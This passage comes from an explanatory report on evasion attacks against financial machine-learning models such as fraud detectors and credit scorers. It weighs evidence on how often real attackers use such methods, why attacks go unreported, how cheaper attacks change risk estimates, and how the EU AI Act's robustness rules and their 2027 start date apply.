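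The formula treats p as fixed, although attackers respond to defences. With a fixed p, a defence that halves the success rate prevents half the losses. If the defence also makes disguises unprofitable and thieves give up, it prevents all the losses. Some thieves will move to another bank instead, which helps the first bank but not its competitors.

A low p can therefore be misleading. A bank that sees no attacks after hardening its model might decide the defence is unnecessary and remove it, and the thieves might then return. Attacks may also be rare because other kinds of fraud are easier, such as tricking customers into making transfers themselves. Raff and colleagues expect that attacking models will eventually become the easiest option if firms improve only their other defences, so they recommend including robustness in long-term plans.

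### What attackers actually do

Many real attackers seem to rely on simple methods. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, and found no incidents caused by adversarial examples. They also found that most of the web pages on which a commercial phishing detector gave uncertain results were unlike its training data, and others used easy tricks known for decades.

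An attacker also has to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam detector has four layers that mix machine learning with other methods, and the first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including those that send many queries. Facebook doesn't respond immediately, so spammers may not know which action gave them away. A bank's card limits, fixed rules and delayed investigations probably hinder thieves in similar ways.

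Academic research often overlooks the money and effort an attack takes. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none measured human effort. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team used the fewest queries, 320, but was the last to submit. The third-place team used 608 and was the first to submit. Both teams relied on their knowledge of phishing. A criminal in a hurry might prefer the third-place team's method, even though it used more queries.

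The paper's title is stronger than its evidence. Apruzzese and colleagues acknowledge on their poster that some attackers may compute gradients, although they can't yet prove that any do. A page designed with an algorithm may look the same as one made by hand. However, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on detecting network intrusions, still repeats that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to avoid detection.

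Attackers don't need gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that they could try random changes and keep the best ones. The fraudsters who changed cards and devices after each rejected payment were doing something similar by hand. A bank therefore has more reason to test its model against simple trial and error than against an attacker who knows everything about it.

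Surveys suggest that outsiders often lack the access researchers assume. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, questioned 271 people who work with AI. Outsiders had the access needed for white-box evasion in 4.1% of cases and for black-box evasion in 34.6%. Only 6.6% of respondents said outsiders could access their training data. Almost 37% allowed outsiders no queries and about 16% allowed fewer than 100, but another 16% set no limit. Most of the black-box attacks the study compared needed 100 to 1,000 queries, and fewer than 5% of respondents reported a limit in that range.

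These figures show what outsiders could do, not how often they attack. Only about 13 respondents worked in finance or insurance, so the survey is weak evidence about banks. Grosse and colleagues also mention their own earlier survey, in which practitioners reported real cases of evasion and poisoning, so the incident database may have missed some attacks.

### Telling an attack from ordinary fraud

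Suppose a thief uses a stolen card to buy £40 of groceries and the bank's fraud detector approves the payment. The detector has made a mistake, but if the thief just wanted groceries, this is ordinary fraud. It is an evasion attack if the thief chose that amount or shop to get past the detector. One test is whether the thief would have acted differently against a different detector, but a bank can seldom tell this from one payment.

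Deliberate evasion does happen, as with the falsified transactions at Tan and colleagues' payment company, account nurturing, and the masks worn to get past ID.me's face recognition. None of these required calculating a perturbation.

Most of the evidence about price predictors and credit scorers comes from laboratory demonstrations. Their success rates show that the models have weaknesses but don't measure how often criminals exploit them, so a firm can't use those rates as its value of p.

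### Why attacks may go unnoticed or unreported

A successful evasion attack looks like a normal approval. If the cardholder complains, the bank records a fraud, but that record doesn't show whether the thief had tested the detector first. A lender sees a borrower who stopped paying, but honest borrowers sometimes stop paying too. A trading firm has even less evidence, because its predictor is often wrong even without an attack and the orders on the exchange are anonymous.

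Firms also have reasons not to disclose attacks, since a public report could help other attackers, worry customers and lead to lawsuits. Some of the cases Raff and colleagues describe became public because researchers found the weakness and reported it to the company, which criminals have no reason to do. Raff and colleagues also left out cases that relied only on human effort, so their list excludes many of the attacks that thieves are most likely to carry out.

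This makes it hard to know how common attacks are, but it doesn't justify assuming a high value of p. A bank can look for evidence in its own records, for example by counting how often a declined payment is soon followed by a slightly different one that succeeds. Some of those retries will come from honest customers whose cards were declined by mistake.

### Rare losses and cheaper attacks

A firm can face a ruinous loss even when its average expected loss is small. A 1-in-500 chance each year of losing $200 million has an expected cost of $400,000 a year, the same as 800 disguised payments of $500 a year. A firm with $100 million of capital could absorb the payments but not the single loss. Cohen and colleagues warn that important but rare events seldom appear in financial data, and that models trained on such data tend to favour the most common outcome. Past records are therefore a poor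 guide to both the size of a rare loss and the model's behaviour when it happens. A limit on orders or payouts offers protection besides hardening, since it can cap the loss whatever the cause.

Attacks are also likely to become cheaper. The head of AI at the security company Sophos, quoted by Apruzzese and colleagues, said that most of the cost is in building a tool that can produce many different attacks without leaving an obvious pattern, not in calculating an adversarial example. AI coding tools can now do much of that engineering. They can also reduce the human effort involved, which Apruzzese and colleagues found was missing from research on attack costs. A bank that set p from 2023 evidence should therefore check the value again.

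Lunghi and colleagues warn that hardening a model when there is no threat may cause an unjustifiable loss of accuracy. They also note that training against one kind of attack typically doesn't protect a model against others. A bank could prepare for cheaper attacks by training a hardened model now and running it alongside the current one, without letting it make decisions. The bank would then know how many extra false alarms to expect if it had to switch.

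### What the law requires, and from when

The EU's AI Act has rules on resistance to attack for "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives credit scoring that can deny someone a loan as an example. According to Mondaq's *High risk AI in financial services*, systems intended mainly to detect fraud are not high-risk, and those used against money laundering normally aren't either. The Act's list of high-risk uses doesn't include share trading. The rules therefore apply to a lender's credit scorer but not to a card-fraud detector, which probably faces far more attempts to fool it.

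The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They must resist unauthorised outsiders who try to change their outputs by exploiting vulnerabilities. "Where appropriate", they must include measures against poisoning and adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning after deployment must limit the risk that biased outputs affect their later inputs.

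Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires technical solutions to suit the circumstances and the risks, but it doesn't require adversarial training. A lender could therefore argue that checking payslips protects its credit scorer better than hardening it would. It is less clear whether an applicant who lies on the lender's own form counts as an unauthorised outsider exploiting a vulnerability. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte et al., 2025) identifies shortcomings in these provisions and calls for closer links between the legal terms and machine-learning research.

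These duties don't apply to credit scoring and the other uses on the Act's list until 2 December 2027, the start date set by *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which has been in force since 27 July 2026. Systems already in use by then are covered only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a private lender that introduces a credit scorer in November 2027 could remain outside the rules for years. Routine retraining on new data probably wouldn't count as a significant design change, but switching to a different kind of model might.

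Lenders also lack detailed guidance on what "appropriate" means. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published quality management standard for high-risk systems. The other standards are still in development.

Financial regulation already imposes broader duties. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required financial firms to manage and test the security of their IT systems and to report major incidents to supervisors. Those reports needn't become public, so a supervisor could know about an attack that is missing from an incident database. EU rules on algorithmic trading require firms to test their trading programs and be able to cancel all their orders in an emergency. In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, in effect since May 2024, call for independent validation and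 continued monitoring of banks' models. None of these rules sets a minimum accuracy for a model under attack.
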